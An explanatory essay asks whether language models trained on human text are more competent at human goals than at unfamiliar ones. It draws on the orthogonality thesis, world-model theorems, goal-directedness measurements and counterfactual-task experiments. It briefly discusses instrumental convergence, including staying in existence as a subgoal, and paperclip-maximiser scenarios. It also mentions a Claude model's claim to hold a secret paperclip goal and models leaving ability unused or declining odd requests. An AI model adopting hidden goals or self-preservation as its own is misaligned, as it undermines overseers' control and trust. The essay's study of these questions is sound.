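# Does Training on Human Data Make AI Better at Human Goals Than at Others?

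## The argument from language models to arbitrary goals

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. A single model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program, plan a holiday and write a villain's dialogue, switching tasks whenever a user changes the instructions. Some people take this versatility as evidence that a capable machine could serve any goal, a claim older than the models. But nearly every goal anyone has tried the models on is one that people already pursue and write about. A system that learned from human writing might be good at human goals in particular, and its users would rarely notice because they use it for human goals.

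### Where the abilities come from

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Over a very large body of text, this lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model assigns to token xₜ given all the tokens before it.

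That quantity does not refer to any task. A model develops abilities because it needs them to predict well. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" takes some grasp of long multiplication, and continuing a story takes some grasp of people. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly seeking for himself. To write the next sentence well, a model needs a representation of what each of them wants.

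In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers show the model sample dialogues, or reward some of its responses and penalise others, until it behaves as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mainly refines one of the many personas, or characters with beliefs, aims and manners, that the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

### Orthogonality in design and at runtime

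*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the claim about arbitrary goals the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal, or final objective, is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which doesn't include judging whether the ends are sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

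Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, he means the range of possible goals to be wide. His examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate decimals of pi for ever, or maximise the number of paperclips.

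Two different properties go by the name of orthogonality, and language models bear on them differently. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) began as a blog post about how far real learning systems keep their goals apart from the rest of their workings. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong had taken the essay to be about which agents are possible, and found out only from a footnote that it was not. The author then moved the footnote into the main text of *orthogonality is expensive*, which now separates orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. The order of "every" and "some" brings out the difference:

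- Design orthogonality: for every goal, there is some possible agent that pursues that goal capably.
- Runtime orthogonality: there is some one agent that, for every goal, pursues that goal capably once somebody sets it to do so.

A system with three separate parts would have the runtime property. A world model predicts what follows from each action, a reward function ranks the predicted outcomes, and a planner picks the action with the best-ranked outcome. With a different reward function, the same system would work just as well toward a different goal. Many systems that learn by trial and error lack these separate parts. They learn directly which actions earn reward A, and the resulting habits may be very bad under reward B. One could still train a second system for B, so this doesn't count against design orthogonality. The essay's title refers to how demanding runtime orthogonality is.

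### The argument and its sample

Language models look like a case of runtime orthogonality that somebody has already built. The weights stay fixed, the prompt changes, and the system turns to a new purpose. The argument from there to arbitrary goals has three steps:

1. One pretrained model performs well at a great many different objectives.
2. Its competence therefore does not depend on which objective it is serving.
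3. It would therefore serve any other objective as well.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, one of several whom Marks and colleagues credit with the idea of models as simulators of characters, put forward a version of the argument based on prediction. This "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that optimise towards any objectives. The model's power limits how skilled those agents can be, but not how unskilled, because a good predictor can also predict a bad player. Janus compares the relation between the model (the simulator) and the agents (its simulacra) to that between the laws of physics and the things they govern, which include agents with opposite values as well as rocks. Similarly, a model can write both sides of a quarrel, and its objective favours neither side.

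This is the clearest form of the argument for models of human text, but it is easy to overstate what it shows. Janus derives it from two premises: agents with any combination of intelligence and goal are possible (the orthogonality thesis), and agents are in principle predictable. A good enough predictor could therefore predict, and thereby simulate, any of them. Because the orthogonality thesis is a premise, the derivation cannot also be evidence for it. Janus also treats the model's power as a single quantity, the same for every agent it might simulate. That may be true of an ideal predictor, but a real one learned to predict a particular collection of documents. It could be good at simulating a merchant or a general and bad at simulating an agent whose goal appears in none of those documents.

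The objection to the argument is that the objectives at which people have seen language models succeed are a biased sample of all objectives, so step 2 does not follow from step 1. A commenter under *orthogonality is expensive* said that language models have a limited type of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under the training data, which in practice means any goal a human would plausibly have. The commenter guessed that some of this flexibility survives later training by rewards. In another forum discussion, a commenter suggested that such models might turn out to be the only generally intelligent systems and still not exhibit strong orthogonality. If so, people could not necessarily direct them at arbitrary goals.

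The pretraining formula supplies a mechanism for the bias. Every token in the training text counts towards the average, so common purposes carry more weight than rare ones, and training exerts no direct pressure towards skill at an objective that never appears. It can still exert indirect pressure by teaching general methods. A model with a general method for multiplication can solve a problem that nobody has written out, and a general method of planning would likewise extend to purposes that the text never mentions. Most of the disagreement is about how much of what pretraining produces is general method and how much is a very large stock of skills that do not extend far beyond their usual purposes.

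Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the objection by explaining why goals and knowledge should be linked. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 words, and no computer could score them all against a goal. Language models avoid this problem by going directly to continuations that are plausible in context. They learn what is plausible from human writing, which mixes what people know with what they care about. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that forcing one to maximise a single quantity would make it less intelligent.

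If he is right, a model with an alien objective would lose its sense of relevance and so become less competent. But the counting argument shows only that a capable system needs shortcuts, not that those shortcuts must carry human values. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves, for example, acquire superb shortcuts that serve one fixed aim. The argument does make it plausible that shortcuts learned from human text will suit human purposes best, which an experiment could test.

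### Objectives that people pursue, describe or never mention

Checking the argument requires knowing which objectives count as alien. Human-typical objectives are ones that people commonly pursue and write about, such as cutting the cost of a delivery round or passing an exam. The training data contain plans for reaching them and accounts of how those plans went wrong. Other objectives, most famously maximising paperclips, appear in text although hardly anyone pursues them. Unrepresented objectives are those that people neither pursue nor describe, so the data contain almost no examples of them. One such objective would be to keep the number of open doors in a town equal to the number of left-handed people awake there. Every word in that instruction is familiar, but there is no body of advice on how to do it and no record of anyone having tried.

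The boundaries between these classes are unclear, even in Bostrom's examples. People do compute pi to record lengths, though not as their only goal.

Maximising paperclips is an absurd goal, but it is too well known in the field to test how a model handles unfamiliar ones. A model can learn how people make paperclips from text about wire, factories and supply chains, and how a paperclip maximiser would behave from the large literature about that imaginary machine. Heylighen argues that a language model asked to design a system for maximal paperclip production would never propose human flesh as raw material, since nothing in its training points that way, except perhaps the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. Because of those commentaries, a model that played the maximiser well might be imitating what it had read. Marks and colleagues similarly trace a Claude model's claim to have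 a secret paperclip goal to stories about AI.

So a model's success at a goal described in its training data is weak evidence about how it would do at goals missing from that data. Failure would be more informative, because a model that did badly at a strange goal even with descriptions to draw on would probably not do better without them.

Bostrom also provides a good reason to expect unrepresented objectives to be less of an obstacle than they look. He argues that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt many of the same subgoals, such as staying in existence, because these are useful for almost any goal. He calls this instrumental convergence. Anyone in charge of the doors and the left-handers would need money, sensors, the householders' consent and a reliable crew. Human writing is full of instruction on how to get all of these, so most of a plan for a bizarre goal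 might consist of ordinary steps.

The unfamiliar part would be judging which outcomes are better. If the count is off by forty at three in the morning, the planner would have to decide whether it is wiser to shut doors or to wake people. Human experience offers no ready answer, so the planner would have to work one out from the objective itself. The smaller the share of such judgements in a task, the less the strangeness of the final objective should matter. This also makes test results hard to interpret, since a model can do well at an odd objective because nearly all the work lay in the familiar subgoals.

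### What a fair test would have to hold fixed

The relevant measure is the competence gap, which is the difference in performance between a familiar and an unfamiliar version of a task of equal intrinsic difficulty. If a model scores 90 per cent on the familiar version and 60 per cent on the unfamiliar one, the gap is 30 points, but only if the two are equally hard.

That condition matters because some objectives are hopeless for everyone. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that wants a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, to equal zero as often as possible. No one could work out how to achieve that, however large the payment, so a model's failure at it would not be evidence of a preference for human goals. To test whether a goal is tractable, Yudkowsky imagines rich aliens offering a million dollars for each paperclip.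 People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so this goal is tractable. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as he states it, is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be just as capable as one that makes them for pay. The difficulty is in working out which actions lead to the outcome, and wanting the outcome does not add to it.

His thought experiment relies on people's ability to pursue a strange goal when paid to. It also suggests a comparison for language models. If competent people, given the same information and a reason to try, do about as well on the unfamiliar version of a task as on the familiar one, then a model's drop in performance on the unfamiliar version probably reflects a gap in its competence rather than a harder task. The comparison is imperfect because people's habits may also favor the familiar version.

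An experiment can also make different parts of a task unfamiliar. Take a model that plans rounds for a delivery firm:

| What changes | What the firm asks for | What stays ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| The means | The plan must be in a notation that somebody invented last week | Roads, vans and the wish to save money |
| The rules of the world | Vans burn less fuel the more they carry | The notation and the wish to save money |
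| The final objective | Parcels left at the depots each night must match successive digits of pi | The notation, the roads and the vans |

A drop in performance would have a different explanation in each row. With a new notation, the model may know what to do but fail to express it correctly. New rules contradict what the model knows about the world, so it has to set aside what is normally true about fuel. The parcels and the digits of pi change only what counts as a good result, so all that knowledge still applies. Only this last change bears directly on the orthogonality thesis. Tests with unfamiliar notations and rules are easier to construct and score, and they show how strongly a model relies on what it has usually seen, but applying their results to strange goals requires a further inference.

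### Inability and unwillingness

A low score can also mean that a model had the ability and did not use it. Post-training makes some responses much more likely than others, so a model might decline an odd request, or give it a cursory answer, for reasons unrelated to skill. Similarly, Heylighen's claim about human flesh concerns what a model is likely to propose. It doesn't address how well the same model could plan if something led it to pursue that goal.

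Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure the two separately. They test a model on the parts of a task, calculate how well it would do on the whole if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with how well it does in fact:

goal-directedness = (A − B) / (C − B)

Here A is the model's actual average score, B is the average score of random actions, and C is the average score the model would get if it fully used its measured abilities. A value of 1 means the model fully uses those abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

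One of their tasks is to build the highest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes with an instrument that is typically off by a tenth of the true height. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the best pair is 17. Suppose a model's measuring skill, tested alone, would let it reach 16.8, but it actually reaches 16.2. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67, which means it left about a third of its ability unused.

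Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 (full goal-directedness) on at least some tasks. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower. Adding encouragement to the prompt reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. No model could plan and build two towers of equal height without mistakes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness on that task, so their errors came mostly from a lack of ability.

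A raw score would have been misleading even on the block tasks, which are ordinary, and the problem is worse for unrepresented objectives. The method assumes that a model can work out how the parts of a task fit together. Reading the transcripts confirmed this for the block tasks, but the assumption is most likely to fail when the objective is strange. A model might handle every subgoal well without working out how they combine to achieve the objective, and the formula would then record a planning failure as reluctance.

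### What an existence claim leaves open

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that it concerns which agents are possible. Yudkowsky glosses it as "there exists at least one possible agent such that...", where the agent can have any design, and says the thesis need not hold for every architecture or every way of building agents. His example of a design for which it fails is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about direct functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily rework to care about making large diamonds. Bostrom also notes that his claim is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

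The answer is correct. Refuting design orthogonality would require a tractable goal that no possible agent could pursue capably, and a competence gap in language models, however wide, does not show that such a goal exists. By the same logic, the success of language models at human-typical objectives does very little to support the thesis, because people already showed that capable agents can have goals of that kind. Design orthogonality has to rest on other grounds, such as the mathematical descriptions of idealised agents that Yudkowsky cites, in which the goal is a free choice.

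Some recent critics accept the logical possibility but argue about which agents will come to exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that, among agents which compete and improve themselves, those with goals that favour intelligence and keeping options open have a systematic advantage. This claim is about competition, so it could hold whether or not training on human data leaves any skew.

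The skew does threaten the runtime claim for the kind of systems people now build. If a model that learned mostly from human-made data keeps its competence when someone gives it a final objective not represented in that data, step 3 of the argument is true of these systems, even though step 2 never followed from step 1. If it doesn't, the model will be worse at pursuing an alien goal, at least until further training removes the handicap.

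## A theorem linking breadth of goals to knowledge of the world

A machine could do well at a wide range of goals in two ways. It could know what its actions lead to and use that knowledge to plan, or it could have learned a separate routine for every goal. Only a machine with such knowledge has an obvious way to handle a goal it wasn't trained on. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that once the routines cover enough goals with enough steps, they must contain this knowledge too, because an observer can reconstruct from them how the environment behaves.

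### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks one of at least two actions. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), doesn't depend on earlier states or actions and doesn't change over time. The agent sees the current state in full and can eventually reach any state from any other.

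A world model here is any set of estimates of these transition probabilities with a limit on their error. Common usage is looser. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models, and notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment.

The simplest goal is to bring about one of a set of target situations now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine simple goals into chains, whose steps the agent must complete in order, and into alternatives, where completing any one is enough. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest chain.

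The agent receives a goal and chooses actions in the light of that goal and of what has happened so far. It does not have to be perfect. The assumption is that, for every goal of depth n or less,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible strategy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. This is an assumption about performance only. The agent could be a planner, a neural network trained by rewards or an enormous lookup table.

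### How an observer recovers the probabilities

Suppose a robot can pull a lever, and each pull opens a hatch with probability 0.35. An observer does not know this probability and cannot look inside the robot, but can give it goals and watch what it does. The observer asks the robot either to press a green button and then have the hatch open on at most k of the next ten pulls, or to press a red button and then have it open on more than k.

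The robot has no influence over the hatch, so its only real decision is which button to press. A robot that knows the hatch will press the button with the better odds:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Red |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Green |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Green |

The observer starts at k = 0 and raises k by one each time. A perfect robot presses red until k reaches 3 and then switches to green. Dividing 3 by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.3, which is off by 0.05.

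If the robot is less reliable, the observer can locate the switch less precisely. With δ = 0.2, the robot may press the worse button if that button's chance is at least 80 per cent of the better one's. At k = 3 the two chances are close enough that it may press either button, but at k = 2 and k = 4 it has to press the better one. It therefore switches at 3 or at 4, and the observer's estimate is 0.3 or 0.4. With δ = 0.7 the switch could come anywhere from 2 to 5. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to build a model of the whole environment.

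Each pull adds two steps to the chain (getting to the lever and pulling it, then getting the required outcome) and the button adds one, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the hatch and a perfect robot, this limit is about 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. A robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 201 has the same limit as a perfect robot at depth 21, because the greater depth offsets its lower success rate. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge of its surroundings to achieve even a modest fraction of the best possible success rate on all goals that involve very long chains of steps.

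A wide range of goals does not have this effect if every goal concerns only the very next step. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that an agent can be perfect at all such goals while an observer learns nothing from its choices about the size of any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

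The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If the hatch opened once in a thousand pulls, a perfect robot at depth 21 would press green from the start, and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. So an agent can be competent at goals of moderate depth and know almost nothing about rare events. Some strange objectives may depend on those events, which ordinary objectives give nobody a reason to track.

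### Which goals the agent must already handle

The theorem's premise covers every combination of simple goals up to a given depth, and nobody would ever want most of these. For example, people neither pursue nor describe the observer's own goal, with its buttons and its quota of hatch openings. Language models' success at typical human goals therefore does not establish the premise, so the theorem cannot be used to conclude that they contain a world model and would also succeed at goals not represented in human data.

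However, the premise is stronger than the proof requires. The observer needs only about n of these either-or goals to recover one transition probability. Richens and colleagues suggest that many other sets of simple tasks would also work, and that learning such a set would give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. Nobody has shown that the tasks people write about form such a set, but the guess isn't unreasonable, given how varied those tasks are.

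Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reduced the requirement further. His observer offers the agent only two alternatives at a time, such as one opening of the hatch or a run of five failures. The agent's choices are enough to recover the probabilities, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem. He also extended the original result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state.

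The goals in Cifuentes's proof take little skill to achieve. They have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever as often as it needs to. It only has to get the first move right, where it judges which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes notes that his result for partly hidden environments might be false if slowness were penalized. He also notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent could be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. The theorem therefore links breadth of goals to knowledge of the probabilities, but has little bearing on practical skill at acting on that knowledge.

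The agent in these proofs also receives its goal as an exact formula. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier results all rely on an explicit label for the task or environment, and studies agents that must infer their situation from experience. A language model is in between, because a prompt states the goal but leaves much of it to interpretation.

Richens and colleagues tested their extraction procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then applied the procedure using a simplified version of the either-or goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For agents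 with 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because deeper goals cannot reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have. These agents had an explicit world model and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore supports the procedure, but it provides little evidence on whether a system built without an explicit model and planning would develop a world model by itself.

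The theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged world. Richens and Everitt had proved a similar result in 2024 for agents that adapt to changes in the world itself, showing that such agents must know what causes what. From the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a changed goal. So a model that does badly when an experiment changes the rules of a familiar task might have done better with a new objective under the old rules.

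### From a world model to a plan

The theorem shows that competence implies knowledge of the world, but such knowledge does not guarantee competence. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could know every transition probability and still fail at most goals because it plans badly. Their proof also shows only that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

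A planner must also turn the objective into a test that it can apply to predicted outcomes, and then find actions whose outcomes pass. Finding those actions takes the most computation. In an environment with only 20 states, a planner can work backwards from the target and record the best action for each state. The real world has far too many states for that, so a planner needs shortcuts, as in Heylighen's counting argument.

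*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by Beren Millidge, distinguishes two ways to choose an action. A direct optimiser computes its answer when the problem comes up, for example by searching through possible moves. An amortised optimiser has learned from many solved examples to go straight from a problem to an answer. Training it takes a lot of computation, but it can then produce each answer with little. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that relies on stored solutions has to learn from millions of games.

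The strongest game-playing systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, searches ahead but uses learned guesses to decide where to search. These guesses make it difficult to change the objective. Suppose we ask a chess program built this way to get its own king to the far side of the board as early as possible. The rules still hold and the search still works, but the program learned to favor positions that tend to lead to a win, so its guesses will steer the search away from moves that serve the new goal.

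How well a language model performs on a new objective should therefore depend on how much it computes and how much it retrieves. Millidge regards step-by-step reasoning in text as a very basic form of planning. Since he wrote the essay, developers have begun training models to reason at length before they act, which has moved language models some way towards computing their plans. His doubts about how far neural networks can go beyond their training data apply most strongly to answers a model produces without reasoning step by step first.

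### Strange ends and ordinary means

Transition probabilities do not depend on anyone's goals. The hatch opens on 35 per cent of pulls whether the robot's goal is to keep it open or to keep it shut. A system that has such knowledge can use it for any objective, and this is the best reason to expect competence to transfer broadly. Human writing describes how metals melt, how officials grant permits and how crowds behave when a train is late, and nearly every project needs knowledge of this sort. Bostrom argues, under the name instrumental convergence, that projects with very different ends also share subgoals such as acquiring money.

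*Orthogonality*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the comparison between making things for pay and wanting them for their own sake, this time using tiny titanium cubes as the example. Someone who has to sell a great many cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop making them because they are boring. For every mind that could make cubes efficiently if paid enough, there is another possible mind that would act on the same calculations because it wants the cubes themselves.

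This is hard to fault as an argument about motives. But it assumes a mind that can already make the cubes, which is easy to grant because people mine, refine and machine titanium and have written about it in detail. Making the cubes out of desire rather than for payment is the same task with a different motive, and a competence gap would come from a change in the task. For a system that learned from human text, the argument therefore supports transfer to odd motives, but supports transfer to odd objectives only to the extent that they call for work people already know how to do.

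Heylighen objects to the idea of shared subgoals. A paperclip maximiser with the subgoal of removing every obstacle to production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, find a remedy for each, and check how the remedies interact. (Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust.) The list never ends, so no amount of intelligence could complete it. That is true, but the manager of an ordinary paperclip factory faces the same list and copes by attending to the few obstacles that usually matter. Insurance records and maintenance manuals are full of advice about which obstacles those are. A model that has learned this advice can use it to pursue a strange objective, as long as the usual obstacles are the ones that threaten that objective.

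### What full generality costs

*Orthogonality is expensive*, also by Millidge, gives two reasons why a system that can pursue any goal needs more resources than a specialized one. Planning afresh at every step takes much more computation than using stored responses. A system trained only on rewards for one objective saves even more, because it can ignore any information that doesn't affect those rewards, but it can't recover that information if the objective later changes. A fully general system would, at the limit, have to keep everything, since any fact might matter to some possible goal.

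In the 20-state environment, an agent whose only goal is to reach one particular state can manage with a list of 20 actions, one for each state. A full world model of the same environment has up to 500 non-zero probabilities, because each of the 100 pairs of state and action can have five outcomes, and the agent would still need a planner to use it. The theorem and Millidge's argument are compatible, because an agent with one goal can do without the world model that any agent good at enough long goals must have. Millidge expects both people and powerful neural networks to fall somewhere between these extremes, and thinks the important question is how steeply the resources an agent needs increase as it becomes more general.

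Pretraining does a large part of this work in advance. A model that has to predict text on every subject can't discard what it knows about titanium just because its next user will want a poem. It can neglect only what doesn't help to predict text, but that includes whatever people never wrote down because they had no use for it. Writers have therefore already made the selection that Millidge describes before any training begins, and later training on a narrow set of rewards may repeat it. Pretraining makes a model far more general than a single reward would, but the model is most general on subjects that interest people.

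### Intelligence with values built in

Heylighen goes further than Millidge and doubts that real-world intelligence can be separated from values at all. He argues from biology that natural selection shaped what animals know and what they prefer together, since both served survival and growth. He borrows the idea of a vicarious selector from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. This is an internal mechanism that rules out a bad action before natural selection can act on it. For example, an animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out and so avoids the poison. Its dislike of the taste is both a preference and a prediction of illness. Vision also picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background. If Heylighen is right, an animal has no neutral store of facts that would serve some other creature's goals equally well.

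The inference from animals to language models is less secure. A single pressure selected both an animal's knowledge and its preferences. A pretrained model, however, learns to predict the words of a vast number of people who wanted different and often incompatible things. To predict a trial transcript, for example, it has to model the aims of both the prosecution and the defence. Its knowledge therefore reflects many people's values rather than fitting a single set of its own.

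Heylighen himself draws much of this contrast, holding that AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values, and that their goals come from their users. He also attributes the success of language models to how readily they adapt to context, even when their answers to different prompts imply inconsistent values. Such a system can already switch goals at runtime to a considerable degree, at least among those in its training text. So the fact that evolution made animal intelligence value-laden doesn't show that a trained model can serve only the values it learned from.

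A weaker claim still holds, which is that the sense of relevance a model learns from human text suits human purposes best. Such a model can advise the buyer or the seller, but it may guess poorly about what matters for an objective that nobody has held. In Millidge's argument, the model lacks information that it can get only by observing the world, whereas in Heylighen's it attends to the wrong things, which it might correct by reasoning carefully from the objective.

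### Brass plates and pigeons

Suppose somebody asks a model to have a brass plate bearing the number 41 fixed to every lighthouse in Europe. The purpose is baffling, but the work consists of tracing owners, writing letters, raising money, and hiring and insuring climbers. Now suppose the goal is to keep the pigeons in a city square equally divided between sun and shade all day, using only the timing of the fountain. No trade or manual covers this, and every decision depends on how the pigeons react to the water, how quickly they get used to it, and where the edge of the shade has moved.

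Everyone in this debate should expect the model to do well with the brass plates. Someone who believes in broad transfer would expect it because the knowledge and subgoals are ordinary. On Millidge's argument, the reason is that the model has stored solutions for nearly every step, and on Heylighen's, it is that common sense is a good guide to what matters. Success at objectives like this therefore doesn't help us choose between these views.

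The pigeon task would distinguish between the views. If competence transfers broadly, the model should do poorly on the first morning and then improve quickly. It can learn from human writing how to run a trial, keep a tally and adjust a control. If it applied these methods, it would build a small world model of the square and plan from it. People would also do poorly that morning, so the model should fall behind on this task no more than they do.

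If Millidge is right, the drop would probably be larger and last longer. He thinks people can shift flexibly from habit to deliberate planning when a task is new, and a model that depends more on stored solutions would have less to fall back on. Its performance might not recover until further training gave it solutions for this square, and training by rewards can provide those only if the model sometimes tries a timing that works. On Heylighen's account, the kind of mistakes would matter as well as their number. Much of what people have written about pigeons in public squares is about getting rid of them, so the model might keep drifting towards scaring the birds away, even though its objective concerns where pigeons stand and an empty square doesn't help with that.

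## Familiar tasks with one convention changed

The pigeon task would change a model's goal. Most experiments so far have made a smaller change. Researchers take a task that models do well and alter one convention, such as the base for writing numbers. The drop in performance is a fairly direct measure of the competence gap.

### Eleven tasks in two versions

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these experiments. Ordinary tests give a model new problems to solve under the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues instead changed the conditions, writing a counterfactual version of each of 11 tasks that changed one convention or rule but required the same reasoning. A model with a general method should do about as well on both versions, while a model whose method only works under the usual conditions should do worse on the counterfactual one.

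One of the sums in the version published in 2024 is 27 + 62. The answer is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. Anyone who can add in base 10 already knows the procedure and only has to carry at a different point.

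A model could also fail by missing the instruction and carrying on in base 10. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues gave each model a much easier question that depends on the same rule. For base 9 they asked which number comes next after a given one (after 8 comes 10). For a version of chess with the knights and bishops swapped, they asked where those pieces start. The table gives results for GPT-4, in per cent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

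| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Score, usual | Score, changed | Easy check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a four-move chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
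| Complete a set of three cards in the game SET | Normal rule | Different rule for the number on the cards | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. GPT-4 correctly identified where the pieces stood but scored barely above that when judging whether the moves were legal. The three other models in the study also did worse on most of the changed tasks, but their results are harder to interpret. Claude 1.3, for example, fell from 98.7 per cent in base 10 to 0.9 per cent in base 9, but it also failed the easy check more than half the time.

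The two versions are not always equally hard. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and that a musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it. They didn't test people, but they suggest that people might also do worse on the changed versions under time pressure, though they would get them right with unlimited time. That is plausible for base 9 but less obvious for chess.

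### How much rarity explains

If accuracy drops because a model has seen the changed version less often, it should drop less on more common variants. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent in base 8 and 63 per cent in base 16, but only 23 per cent in base 9 and 38 per cent in base 11. Closeness to base 10 can't explain this difference, because 9 and 11 are closer to 10 than 8 and 16 are. Step-by-step prompting narrowed the gap, mostly by raising GPT-4's scores in bases 9 and 11, but also by lowering its score in base 8.

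Wu and colleagues found something similar with guitar chords. GPT-4 gave the correct finger positions for 42.5 per cent of chords in standard tuning. Its best result in an altered tuning was 25.8 per cent in drop-D, a popular tuning that lowers the bottom string by a whole tone. This is only weak evidence that a tuning's popularity helps, because GPT-4 got two fewer chords right out of 120 (24.2 per cent) in an unusual tuning that raises the next string by a whole tone.

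Compass directions provide a cleaner comparison. The model had to give the coordinates of objects in a room, and it placed all of them correctly 98 per cent of the time under the usual convention. This fell to 71 per cent with north and south swapped, and to 23 per cent with east and west swapped. Each swap reverses one axis, so the two should be equally hard. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contain plenty of code with north and south in effect reversed because the vertical axis points down in some graphics libraries.

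GPT-4 also improved when the prompt contained worked examples. With 16 of them, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent, and the gap to base 10 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues stress that the gap did not close and that the gains were levelling off. But about a page of examples recovered most of the loss without any change to the weights. This looks more like the rapid recovery that broad transfer would predict for the pigeon task than like learning a skill the model lacked altogether. The comparison favours the model, though, because someone had to supply correct solutions, and nobody has any for the pigeon task.

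"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes that reasoning and reciting coexist. Where GPT-4 did well on the usual version of a task, it also tended to do relatively well on the changed one, which would be surprising if it had only memorised answers.

### Ciphers and the pull of likely text

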